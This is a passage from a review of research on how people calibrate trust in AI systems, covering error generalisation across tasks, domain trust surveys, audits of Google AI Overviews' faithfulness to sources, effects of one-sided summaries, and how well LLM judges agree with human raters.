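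The same problem affects their finding that people adjusted their expectations upwards when they moved to travel or images, compared with when they moved to grammar. People who moved to images had come from a task where the AI was worse, and people who moved to grammar had come from one where it was better. The adjustments would show this pattern even if everyone carried over part of their previous belief and otherwise expected the same of every task, so they are weak evidence that people distinguished between the subjects.

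### Guessing what a model can do from what it has done

Biswas and colleagues studied moves between whole tasks. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people generalise from one question to another. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and mathematics to logic puzzles.

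For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers had to search for pairs that would change people's minds and show those more often. This is compatible with the carry-over that Biswas and colleagues found, because the amounts of evidence were very different. If one wrong answer lowers a person's estimate of the system's competence in grammar by 3 or 4 points, and three-tenths of that carries over, her estimate for travel should fall by about one point. Most people would report no change after one answer, but after ten the effect is large enough to see.

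When people did generalise, they seem to have used their sense of which questions are related and which are difficult. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the human judgements. It predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry was likely to change people's expectations about metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom would not change their expectations about arithmetic. A right answer to a basic question about colour would have little effect on expectations for a hard chemistry question, but a wrong one was more likely to change them. Across 10,000 random pairs, the predicted chance that a person would revise her belief was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

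These inferences make sense for people, since someone who can't name basic colours probably can't do advanced chemistry either, but they can be wrong about language models. Llama-2 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, computed an economic quantity correctly but failed a simple arithmetic problem. It also correctly tracked the positions of players in an imaginary football team but failed an almost identical question. In both cases, people who had seen the correct answer raised their expectations for the question that the model got wrong.

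Vafa and colleagues use an example from mathematics to show how a better model can lead to worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user sees that the first model is limited and gives it only arithmetic problems, which it always gets right. She concludes that the second is good at mathematics and gives it all three kinds of problem. If there are 100 of each kind, the second model gets 200 right and 100 wrong, while the first gets 100 right and none wrong. She is therefore worse off with the second model only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

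To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared eight of them, the most capable of which was OpenAI's GPT-4. They scored each predicted human belief b as

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not, and α is the extra weight on wrong answers. They then divided the average by the highest score possible. A user who relies on a model when she thinks it more likely right than wrong corresponds to an α of 1, and one who insists on 99% confidence to an α of 99. With equal weights, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. With a weight of 99 it scored lowest, at 0.379, while the best score was 0.392 for Alpaca, a much smaller model.

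This second result supports a narrower claim than "more capable models can do worse". At a weight of 99, almost the whole score comes from questions the model got wrong. The scores mean that people would have given those wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right, whichever model produced them. GPT-4's errors were only a point or two harder to foresee than Alpaca's. The scoring also doesn't penalise a model for making more errors, though the number of errors matters a great deal to a user when errors do serious harm. The beliefs were also predicted by the small language model, and nobody in the study chose questions to give to GPT-4.

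All eight models are now old, and Vafa and colleagues expected that the way people generalise might change as they learn more about language models. A more recent experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), did not find the reaction to surprising errors that the researchers expected. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded.

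People who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24, and those who had seen five bid 21. Errors on simple diagrams lowered bids only slightly more than errors on complex ones (23 cents against 25), a difference that could easily be due to chance. But errors on simple diagrams did lower people's stated expectations of AI more. Anthis and colleagues note that two earlier studies also found that people thought a tool less accurate after it made errors on easy tasks. In the experiments on trust described earlier, what people said also differed from what they did.

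The bids also respond weakly to accuracy. Someone who cares only about average winnings should bid 45 cents if they expect a 90% chance of success and 25 cents if they expect 50%, a drop of 20 cents. Actual bids fell by 6 cents. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that trust changes much less than capability. Part of the gap may be reasonable, since participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their skill or disliked the risk. An average over all diagrams also can't show whether people bid less for the kind of diagram on which they had seen the tool fail, as they would if their reliance tracked its competence.

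### From one bad algorithm to another

A bad experience with one AI system can also affect people's trust in others. According to Biswas and colleagues, *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) found that poor performance by one algorithm reduced people's willingness to use other, unrelated algorithms. Richardson and colleagues propose that the bad experience changes people's beliefs about what humans and AI can achieve together, which would then apply to any algorithm. Biswas and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which people who saw one AI system behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general, while people who saw a human do the same generalised less.

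The calculation for two subjects also applies to two systems, with r now the correlation between their accuracies. Two chatbots trained on much the same text may have similar gaps, so a person who catches one inventing a court case has some reason to doubt the other on law. A sales forecast and a program that sorts photographs may both be called algorithms, but they have little else in common, and a failure of one should hardly affect trust in the other. The plant operators described earlier did judge their controllers separately, but they had direct evidence about each one because they had seen it run separately.

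### Does trust in each subject match accuracy?

People's existing opinions about a subject can affect how much they rely on an algorithm. Castelo and colleagues (2019) found that consumers discounted an algorithm's advice on tasks that seemed subjective or seemed to need human judgement. According to *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), they ran four online laboratory studies with more than 1,400 participants and two online field studies with more than 56,000, and the discount appeared even though algorithms often do better than people on such tasks. If algorithms do often perform better, people relied on them too little because of how the tasks seemed.

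However, "subjective" covers two kinds of task. Whether a particular person will enjoy a film is a matter of taste, but researchers can test an algorithm's prediction by asking her after she watches it. There is no such test for whether the film is good, so nobody can show that an algorithm outperforms people on questions like that. People also do not always discount algorithms on subjective tasks, since Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation even in predictions of romantic attraction.

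For their report *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 about how much they trusted the accuracy of information from several sources. The table shows the answers for AI chatbots.

| | Trust at least somewhat | Trust very much |
|---|---|---|
| **Public services** | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| **Climate change** | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| **Legal matters** | 69.0% | 18.7% |
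| **Health** | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| **Elections** | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| **Personal relationships** | 37.6% | 9.7% |

Trust is nearly uniform across the first five subjects. Each respondent answered for two of the six, so about 670 people rated each subject, and sampling error alone could shift a percentage by three or four points. The two-point gap between law and health therefore means very little. Trust differs clearly only between personal relationships and the other five subjects, as expected from the work on subjective tasks.

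Like other trust ratings, these figures can't show whether trust is too high or too low, but they suggest that people make only coarse distinctions between domains. A chatbot's accuracy on election rules could differ considerably from its accuracy on drug interactions, and ratings this similar would not reflect the difference.

On all six subjects, regular users' odds of trusting a chatbot were 3.3 to 4.5 times those of other people. They may have learned that the answers were good, though they can't have checked many of the answers about law or climate change. Trusting people may also use chatbots more, or good experiences with everyday tasks may have raised regular users' trust in general. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations. Enock and Margetts also found that 31% of regular users turned to a chatbot for personal or emotional support at least occasionally, even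 though trust in chatbots on relationships was low in the population as a whole.

Comparisons between professional fields offer limited evidence on this question. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine themselves as patients while they watched a technician scan a leg for a blood clot, then compared their ratings with those of 157 people in an earlier study of academic advising. In some conditions an AI system corrected the expert's mistakes. Mistakes lowered people's opinion of the expert in both fields, and the size of the effect did not differ systematically between them, even though an error in a medical scan could do more harm than one in choosing a course. But the two studies used different formats, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the effects were equal.

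In medicine, the expert seemed more competent when the AI checked their work automatically than when they worked alone or asked the AI for help. The pattern was different in advising. Trust in the AI barely depended on whether the expert had erred, which was reasonable because the AI's help was always correct. For the same reason, we can't tell whether people would have noticed an AI that was good at one of the jobs and bad at the other. Kim and colleagues also describe a comparison of healthcare, finance and law by Ploug and colleagues, in which the features that mattered most for trust in AI varied by field. Those features may or may not be related to how often a system is right.

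*Trustworthy FinAInce* gave people financial advice written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner or an online community, with the same facts, figures and recommendation in each version. The style still affected their judgements, and did so more broadly than a label saying who had written the advice. People ranked the planner's style highest when there was no label. The advice covered eight decisions that differed in their stakes, their uncertainty and how easily someone could check the advice. These differences mainly affected how well people thought the advice acknowledged risks and how safe it seemed. The stakes of a decision don't show how accurate the adviser is, although it is sensible to be more cautious when they are high.

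### Advice with no right answer

Moral and personal questions may have no correct answers, in which case reliance can't track accuracy. A user can still ask whether an adviser understands her situation and reasons from values she shares. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated the reasons for advice from its conclusion. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday or stay at home and prepare for work. Three AI advisers answered each dilemma. The first recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, but for reasons based on a competing value. The second reasoned from the participant's values but recommended the opposite option. The third matched the participant's values in both its reasons and its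 recommendation.

When people chose which adviser they would ask, they most often picked the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite of the option they were thought to favour (40% of choices, against roughly 30% for each of the others). This suggests that people want more from advice than agreement with their own conclusion. However, the researchers used the questionnaire to infer which option each person favoured, and they may sometimes have been wrong. Someone who values her friends above her career might still want to stay at home that evening, in which case the adviser counted as disagreeing with her actually agreed.

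People became more reluctant as the AI's role grew. When they considered new tasks, they chose none of the advisers 12% of the time for a consultation and 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf. Their preference for the adviser that shared only their reasons also weakened, in favour of the one that matched on both. The advisers were the same in each role, so the change can't reflect a difference in competence. It can still be rational, because a person who only asks for advice can reject it. Park and colleagues asked about hypothetical tasks, and people may be less careful when they need to send a real message.

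A user has little evidence about how good such an adviser is except its agreement with her on other questions, which is the difficulty Elga raised with the example of Ann and Beth. If she asks whether to take a job, she can check parts of the advice, such as whether it describes the employment contract correctly. A correct description is evidence that the adviser understands contracts, but it doesn't settle whether she should take the job.

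### What expertise does outside its own field

A reader who knows a subject well can catch errors that others miss, which should help her judge how far to trust the source on other subjects. The novelist Michael Crichton claimed that people fail to apply what they notice. In a 2002 talk, he described a reader who finds a newspaper article on his own subject full of mistakes, then turns the page and believes the report on a foreign war. Crichton called this "Gell-Mann amnesia", after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had discussed it.

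Crichton's story is an anecdote about newspapers, and the experiments above suggest that people don't usually forget so completely with AI. Participants in the three-task experiment carried over part of a bad impression as well as a good one, and Vafa and colleagues found that wrong answers changed people's expectations elsewhere more often than right answers did. Oddly, Crichton complained about the same full resetting that Biswas and colleagues call rational. His reader doesn't lower his expectation at all, whereas by the earlier formula, if r is 0.5, an expert who expected 90% accuracy in her field and found 70% should expect 10 points less than before in another field.

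However, none of these studies properly tests the story. The researchers gave participants the right answers, so participants did not use years of training to find the mistakes themselves. A proper test would let specialists find a model's errors in their own field, measure how much they rely on the model in another field where they cannot check it, and compare them with people who had seen no errors. It would also need a delay, because the reader in the story has to forget.

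Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman studied "blatant" mistakes, which even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. Across four experiments, people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make such mistakes. In one of the experiments, the effect weakened when the researchers increased participants' expertise. One possible reason is that novices notice only the blatant mistakes and take them as typical, while people who know more can also see what the algorithm got right. If so, experts may tolerate a blatant mistake that leads novices to stop using the algorithm. The novices' reaction seems to differ from the one in the diagram experiment, where errors on simple diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on complex ones. But people may not see an error on a simple diagram as blatant.

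An expert also cannot recognise a model's errors outside her field. Suppose a tax lawyer rejects one in five of a model's answers about tax but has never found fault with its answers about medicine. She may conclude that the model is better at medicine, but finding no errors is not evidence of that when she could not have recognised them.

She may nevertheless be right to rely on the model more for medicine than for tax. Suppose that on a set of yes-or-no questions she is right 95% of the time about tax and 55% about medicine, while the model is right 80% of the time about tax and 70% about medicine. If she had to choose between its answers and her own, she should follow the model on medicine and herself on tax, even though the model is more accurate on tax. A study that recorded only her reliance and the model's accuracy would find that she relied on the model more where it was less accurate,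 and might conclude that she was relying on it badly. If she can ask a doctor who is right 90% of the time on the medical questions, she should do that rather than rely on the model or her own guess.

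## How faithful are AI summaries, and what do readers do with them?

The faithfulness of a summary is how accurately it represents its sources. A summary can mislead people by making a claim that its sources don't support, by leaving out something that changes their meaning, or by faithfully repeating a source that is wrong.

Someone who reads only the summary can't reliably detect any of these failures. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports an AI Overview that described Artemis II, NASA's crewed Moon mission, as orbiting the Moon. According to the pages it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit, but the incorrect sentence is as fluent as a correct one would have been. Omissions, such as the missing context for the liver-test values described earlier, are even harder to notice. When a source is wrong, a faithful summary repeats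 the error and adds a citation, which may make it more convincing.

Readers can reject a claim that conflicts with what they know, but they usually search for things they don't know, and then they have to look outside the summary to check it. They may be able to spot an unsupported claim within a minute by opening the cited page. To find an omission they have to read the whole page, and they can only find an error in the source by comparing it with other sources.

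### How researchers audited Google's AI Overviews

From 13 March to 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues submitted 55,393 trending searches to Google from a server in Virginia. An AI Overview appeared for 7,583 of them (13.7%). The rate was 64.7% for searches worded as questions and 9.5% for other searches. The researchers saved each Overview and the pages it cited, about eight on average.

They then used a language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the Overviews into single factual claims and compare each claim with the text of the cited pages. Grok gave each of 98,020 claims one of five labels.

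| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | The cited pages directly support the claim | 84.6% |
| **Vague** | They support it only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| **Ambiguous** | They contradict each other about it | 1.4% |
| **Incorrect** | They contradict the claim | 2.7% |
| **Omitted** | None of them mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three labels add up to 11.0%, which is the share of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. ("Omitted" here means missing from the sources, not left out of the summary.)

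Unsupported claims seem to cluster in certain Overviews. Every claim had support in 41.9% of Overviews, while fewer than half of the claims had support in 2.7%. If unsupported claims were scattered at random, only about 25% of Overviews with the typical 12 claims would have none. A reader who finds one unsupported claim therefore has reason to doubt the rest of that Overview.

Two people checked 100 of Grok's labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. They confirmed all 60 labels that marked a claim as unsupported, so Grok probably didn't create many false alarms by misreading the pages it had.

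However, the researchers couldn't collect text from social media and video sites, which made up about 14% of the citations. The unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3% if those sites supported every contradicted or missing claim in the Overviews that cited them, which is a very generous assumption. Weather forecasts and school closures also changed before the researchers saved the pages, which made some accurate claims look wrong. The 11% figure is therefore best treated as an upper limit on how often Overviews made claims that their sources didn't support.

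The Overviews could have misled people more often than this. Xu and colleagues compared what the Overviews said with the sources, but didn't look for important facts that the Overviews had left out. They also told Grok to skip advice and recommendations when it extracted claims, so the audit would not have covered a sentence advising the woman in the earlier example to take her painkiller with food. The researchers also didn't test whether the cited pages were true.

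### Why a reputable citation is weak evidence

Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of the cited websites from 0 to 1, using several sets of expert and crowd ratings. Sites that the Overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results. But the first ordinary result scored higher than the Overview's sources, averaging 0.78 compared with 0.74 on searches where both had a score.

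They conclude that source quality and faithfulness are largely independent, but without reporting a correlation between the two. Their figures for separate topics suggest there may be some connection.

| Topic | Searches with an Overview | Average source score | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Health** | 26.6% | 0.74 | 94.8% |
| **Politics** | 7.5% | 0.74 | 93.7% |
| **Science** | 39.9% | 0.77 | 91.8% |
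| **Business and finance** | 26.2% | 0.75 | 91.4% |
| **Technology** | 18.5% | 0.63 | 89.4% |
| **Jobs and education** | 17.1% | 0.69 | 87.7% |
| **Shopping** | 14.6% | 0.62 | 85.9% |

The support figures for the last three topics leave out searches about live information, such as school closures. Summaries were more faithful on topics with better sources. But topics also differ in other ways, such as how quickly the facts change, so the table doesn't show that a reputable source makes a particular claim safer to trust.

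Suppose source quality and faithfulness are independent, and Overviews cite reputable sites for 80% of supported claims and 80% of unsupported ones. A reader who sees a reputable name then learns nothing about whether the site supports the claim, because the chance that it does is still 89%.

The source's reputation does help her judge whether the claim is true. Suppose reputable sites are right 95% of the time and poor ones 70%, and that half of unsupported claims happen to be true. A claim that cites a reputable site is then true about 90% of the time (0.89 × 0.95 + 0.11 × 0.5), and a claim that cites a poor site is true about 68% of the time. Even if the source were never wrong, the figure would be only about 94%, because the Overview might have misreported it.

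### Right answers with inadequate citations

An answer can also be true when its citations don't support it. The AI start-up Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches at the request of the *New York Times*, using questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions for testing language models. *The Indian Express* reports that Oumi found 85% of the AI Overviews accurate in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and 91% in February 2026, after it moved to Gemini 3. More than half of the accurate answers linked to pages that did not completely support them.

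This result is roughly compatible with the 11% in the audit, though it seems much worse. Oumi counted whole answers, while Xu and colleagues counted single claims, and 58% of the Overviews in their audit had at least one unsupported claim.

Oumi's result also complicates the advice to check the links. A reader who accepted only the answers that the cited pages fully supported would reject more than half of the correct ones. If a linked page doesn't mention a claim, the citation is inadequate, but the reader still needs another source to find out whether the claim is true.

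The kind of site an Overview cited was a poor guide to its accuracy. Overviews cited Facebook in 5% of accurate answers and 7% of inaccurate ones. If 91% of all answers are accurate, about 88% of those that cite Facebook are accurate.

Google said that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA itself contains incorrect information. This is a fair objection to the exact percentages, since an error in the answer key can make a correct Overview look wrong. It applies less to the improvement from 85% to 91%, because both tests used the same number of questions from the same benchmark. Oumi also used AI to mark the answers, which may have added errors. SimpleQA questions have one short answer, so the results may not apply to medical advice or disputed subjects.

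### When the wording of a search brings in bad sources

Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam studied Google searches about two conspiracy theories for a week in January 2026. One is that the trails behind aircraft, which believers call "chemtrails", come from secret programmes to change the weather. The other is that "15-minute cities", an urban planning model, are a plot to monitor and control residents. Ramsay (2026) reports in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* that the Overviews generally debunked both theories when searches used a believer's language, though often in a cursory way. But 12.5% of the Overviews about 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

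Searching for "15 minute city segregation" brought up a noticeably different kind of summary from searching for "15-minute cities". Google replied that Overviews, like ordinary search, aim to match web content to the words in a query. If so, people who already suspect a plot may get summaries of pages by others who suspect it too. Such a summary could be faithful to the pages it cites, so checking it against them would find no error.

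### News and research findings

Journalists who assessed AI assistants' answers about the news found problems much more often than the Google audit did. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems (such as missing or misleading attributions), and 20% had major inaccuracies.

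Gemini raised the average considerably. The EBU (2025) reports that 76% of Gemini's answers had significant problems, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three had significant problems in about 35% of theirs on average.

These percentages are higher than the audit's partly because one bad claim is enough for a whole answer to count as flawed. The journalists also judged whether an answer gave enough context and separated opinion from fact, so they could catch some omissions that a comparison of single claims would miss. Their judgments call for some caution because they work for organisations that could lose audiences to AI assistants, but they are also well placed to notice when an assistant has misreported their stories.

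The assistants improved during 2025. ASIS International reports that the BBC found significant problems in 51% of answers to questions about its own news in February, and in 37% in the later study. DW, a German broadcaster that took part in the research, reports in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that the EBU was looking for ways to continue it on a rolling basis. Companies have since replaced the models, so the 2025 figures are a poor guide to current error rates.

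AI summaries of scientific research often mislead by dropping qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, drew broader conclusions than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases. Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns* (2025) describes a summary that endorsed a diabetes drug as an "effective and safe treatment" when the finding was that it was "better than placebo", although a drug can beat a placebo and still be unsafe for many patients.

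The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people. The ratio of frequencies is smaller than the ratio of odds. If 20% of human summaries contained such a generalisation, the odds would be 1 to 4. Odds 4.85 times as high are about 1.2 to 1, or 55% of summaries, which is less than three times as many.

When the researchers told the models to stay faithful to the source and avoid inaccuracies, the summaries were about twice as likely to overgeneralise as when they asked only for the main findings. Newer models were not always more faithful. ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised more than the older GPT-4 and Llama 2, while Anthropic's Claude models produced the most faithful summaries. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and their error rates may not hold for newer ones.

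The 2026 audit of Google offers only limited evidence on whether this problem has lessened. It found support for 91.8% of claims about science, but an Overview can leave out that a trial included only young men and still contradict nothing in the source.

### How a one-sided summary changes readers' minds

An experiment from April 2025 shows that a summary can influence people without containing any new information. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary, at the top or in the middle of the page, that GPT-4o had written from those results with instructions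 to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The team was separate from the Google auditors and had preregistered its main hypotheses.

On a six-point scale, people who saw a summary of the benefits rated the product or practice 0.38 points more favourably than people who saw no summary, and those who saw a summary of the harms rated it 0.40 points less favourably. Each effect is about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person to roughly the 60th percentile of the no-summary group for benefits, or the 40th for harms. Summaries of harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either.

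The summary's position mattered less. Moving it from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes, though the difference was clear only for summaries of harms (0.26 points). The move made no significant difference to intentions or policy views.

The summaries failed by omission, but GPT-4o drew its claims from the results on the page, so they would probably have scored well if compared with their sources. Participants' trust in the summary did not depend significantly on its stance or position. The experiment had no balanced summary, so it can't show whether people would have trusted one more.

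These participants had both sides of the argument in front of them and spent about as long on the page as people without a summary. They may have used the summary to decide which results mattered. Someone in a hurry might sensibly read only the summary, since it is reasonable to expect it to represent the page fairly. People who knew little about the issue were more easily influenced by summaries of benefits, and those who trusted AI in general were more easily influenced by both kinds. The results page was a static image with no working links, and the researchers measured opinions straight afterwards, so the effect could be larger or smaller on people searching for their own reasons.

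### Would a summary make people buy more?

Summaries of product reviews can change what people say they would buy. Alessa (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, reports that people were 32% more likely to purchase a product after reading a language model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* gives the underlying figures. Seventy people read either original reviews or summaries for products such as headsets and radios. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The reported 32% is therefore a difference in percentage points, and the relative increase is about 60%.

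This doesn't show that AI summaries generally raise sales by that much, because the researchers deliberately chose reviews whose summaries had changed the tone drastically, for example from negative to positive. Such changes are rare. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews, and 1.4% to 2.2% of the summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would, if anything, discourage people from buying. It happened in 6% to 7% of summaries by three of the models and 21% of those by the fourth.

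A summary can change a review's tone without distorting it. In one review, a customer praised a tablet's apps and price, complained about its storage, and said they were returning it. The researchers' tone classifier labeled the review neutral and the summary negative, but many readers would find the negative summary fair because the customer was returning the tablet. The summaries also came from small or old models, including GPT-3.5. The purchase experiment is best understood as a test of how much a drastic change of tone can affect readers who never see the original review.

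### How often do people open the sources?

Pew Research Center examined the browsing records of 900 American adults who agreed to share them. In March 2025, 58% of the adults made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* reports that, across nearly 69,000 searches, people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with a summary, compared with 15% of those without one. They clicked a source inside the summary about 1% of the time.

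The drop from 15% to 8% may partly reflect the kind of search, since Google is more likely to summarise results for questions, and a question with a short answer may need no click. A randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, cited in Xu and colleagues' audit of Google, avoids this problem. Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, somewhat less than Pew's relative drop of 47%, and increased searches without any click by 33%. They did not increase users' reported satisfaction.

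People who don't click haven't necessarily relied on the summary. They may have ignored it, known the answer already, searched again, or asked about something too trivial to check. But people click the cited sources so rarely that they can have discovered only a tiny share of unsupported claims that way. Jacob Montgomery, one of the audit's authors, advised that "readers still need to check what they're told", according to his university, WashU (2026). The browsing records suggest that few readers check by opening the citations, and someone who opens one of an Overview's eight sources may not choose the relevant one.

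### Does use vary with faithfulness by topic?

No study described here measured both how faithful summaries were on each topic and how much readers relied on them. Researchers would have to audit the summaries that people in a browsing panel saw, then check whether those people opened the sources more often on topics where the summaries were more often wrong.

Indirect evidence suggests that any connection between how much readers rely on summaries and how faithful the summaries are on a given topic is weak. Across the audit's 19 topics, Google did not show Overviews significantly more often where they were more faithful (correlation 0.31), though this reflects Google's decisions rather than readers'. In the British survey described in the previous section, people trusted chatbots about equally on health, law, climate change and elections. Readers who can't detect failures in summaries also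 have little opportunity to learn which topics have more of them.

For unsupported claims, this insensitivity may do less harm than it seems. When the researchers excluded searches about live information, faithfulness ranged from about 86% to 95% in 18 of the 19 topics. Someone who expected 90% in each of those 18 would be off by at most about five percentage points. The range could be wider for omissions and bad sources, which the audit did not measure, and individual Overviews vary far more than topic averages do.

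The stakes also vary much more than the faithfulness. Health had the best record in the audit, but that figure comes from only 74 Overviews, all for trending searches, and few people who need to know about a drug interaction are making a trending search. Even at the audit's rate for health, an Overview with 12 claims would have up to about a 47% chance of containing at least one that its sources don't support, or less if unsupported claims cluster in the same Overviews. By the rule for when a check is worth making, the woman with the painkiller should still call a pharmacist, while someone reading a less faithful summary about headphones can reasonably leave it unchecked.

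## How well do AI ratings track the quality of what they rate?

Researchers can compare a summary with its sources, but they usually have to check a rating against people's ratings of the same work. In studies from 2026, language models agreed with people fairly well when a mark depended on whether an answer contained something specific, and much less well when it depended on how good the writing was. A teacher can correct for some of the models' errors, but only if she has graded a sample of the same kind of work herself.

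### How an LLM judge produces a score

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or ranks work. Its prompt contains the work, the writer's task, and usually a rubric that lists the criteria and describes what earns each score. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, for example, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 score job-application messages from 1 to 5 on how natural, professional, persuasive and well written they were. They ran it three times on each message and averaged the scores to reduce random variation.

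A researcher can ask a model to rate an essay on each criterion separately or on the whole rubric at once. Separate requests cost more, but they may reduce the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on the others. In pairwise rating, the model picks the better of two essays, and a program works out a ranking from many such choices. A model that marks everything too generously can still rank essays correctly this way, but the ranking doesn't show whether any of them are good.

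### How researchers compare it with people

Percentage agreement can mislead when nearly all the work deserves the same mark. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, studied 631 German students' answers to questions in economics and medicine. For 93% of answers to one economics task, the human raters all agreed on whether the student had made a serious attempt. Yet their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was only 0.15. Nearly every student had made a serious attempt, so raters could agree on most answers by usually saying yes. The low alpha reflects their disagreement about the few poor attempts.

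Cohen's kappa makes a similar correction for two raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A common version, quadratic weighted kappa, treats a disagreement of two marks as four times as serious as a disagreement of one.

Researchers usually compare an AI judge's agreement with human raters to the raters' agreement with one another, which is valid only if both figures measure the same thing. In Morabito and colleagues' study, people worked with a language model to recreate a picture, write an application message and invent funny acronyms. Three human raters scored 54 pieces of work from each task. The table shows how closely their scores correlated with one another and with GPT-5's.

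| | Two human raters | GPT-5 and the average of three raters | Expected for a fourth human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recreating a picture** | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| **Application message** | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| **Funny acronyms** | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| **Average** | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Morabito and colleagues conclude from the first two columns that GPT-5 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. But an average of three people's scores is less noisy than one person's, so it is easier to agree with. If two individual raters have a correlation of r, a fourth rater of the same kind should have a correlation with the average of the other three of about

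r / √((1 + 2r)/3).

The last column applies this formula to the first column. By that standard, GPT-5 did slightly better on the pictures, which had a target to match, than another person would have, and worse on the two writing tasks. But with only 54 pieces of work per task, sampling error could easily shift each correlation by 0.2.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

People can agree because they share a bias. Suppose two teachers' marks each combine an essay's real quality, a shared preference for long essays, and random error. If these parts are independent and have variances of 1, 1 and 0.5, the two teachers' marks have a correlation of 2/2.5, or 0.8, which looks excellent. But the correlation between either teacher's marks and the essays' quality is only 1/√2.5, or 0.63. An LLM judge with the same preference for length would pass a test that compared its marks with these teachers'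 marks. Averaging the marks of many more teachers like them would not raise the correlation with quality above 0.71.

By the same reasoning, an unusually good judge could look bad. Baumartz and colleagues point out that if a model rated answers more accurately than the human raters did, adding it would lower the group's agreement.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a case where agreement with human ratings is weak evidence that an AI can judge quality. People had rated answers to questions from a Reddit forum, some written by ChatGPT and some by Reddit users. Three LLM judges matched between 65% and 72% of the human ratings. A rule based only on whether the author was ChatGPT or a Reddit user matched 68%. One kind of author may have written better answers, but these results don't show that the LLM judges could tell a good answer from a bad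 one by the same kind of author.

### How expectations affect users' ratings

What users have heard about a product can bias their opinions of it, and the main experiment by Morabito and colleagues measured this for language models. They gave each of 162 American crowd workers one of six models from OpenAI's GPT family or Anthropic's Claude family. Before starting, each worker saw a page that described the model accurately, as a better model, or as a worse one.

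People who expected a better model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before using it, compared with 4.79 for people who expected a worse one. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. The model's description had no significant effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model people actually used.

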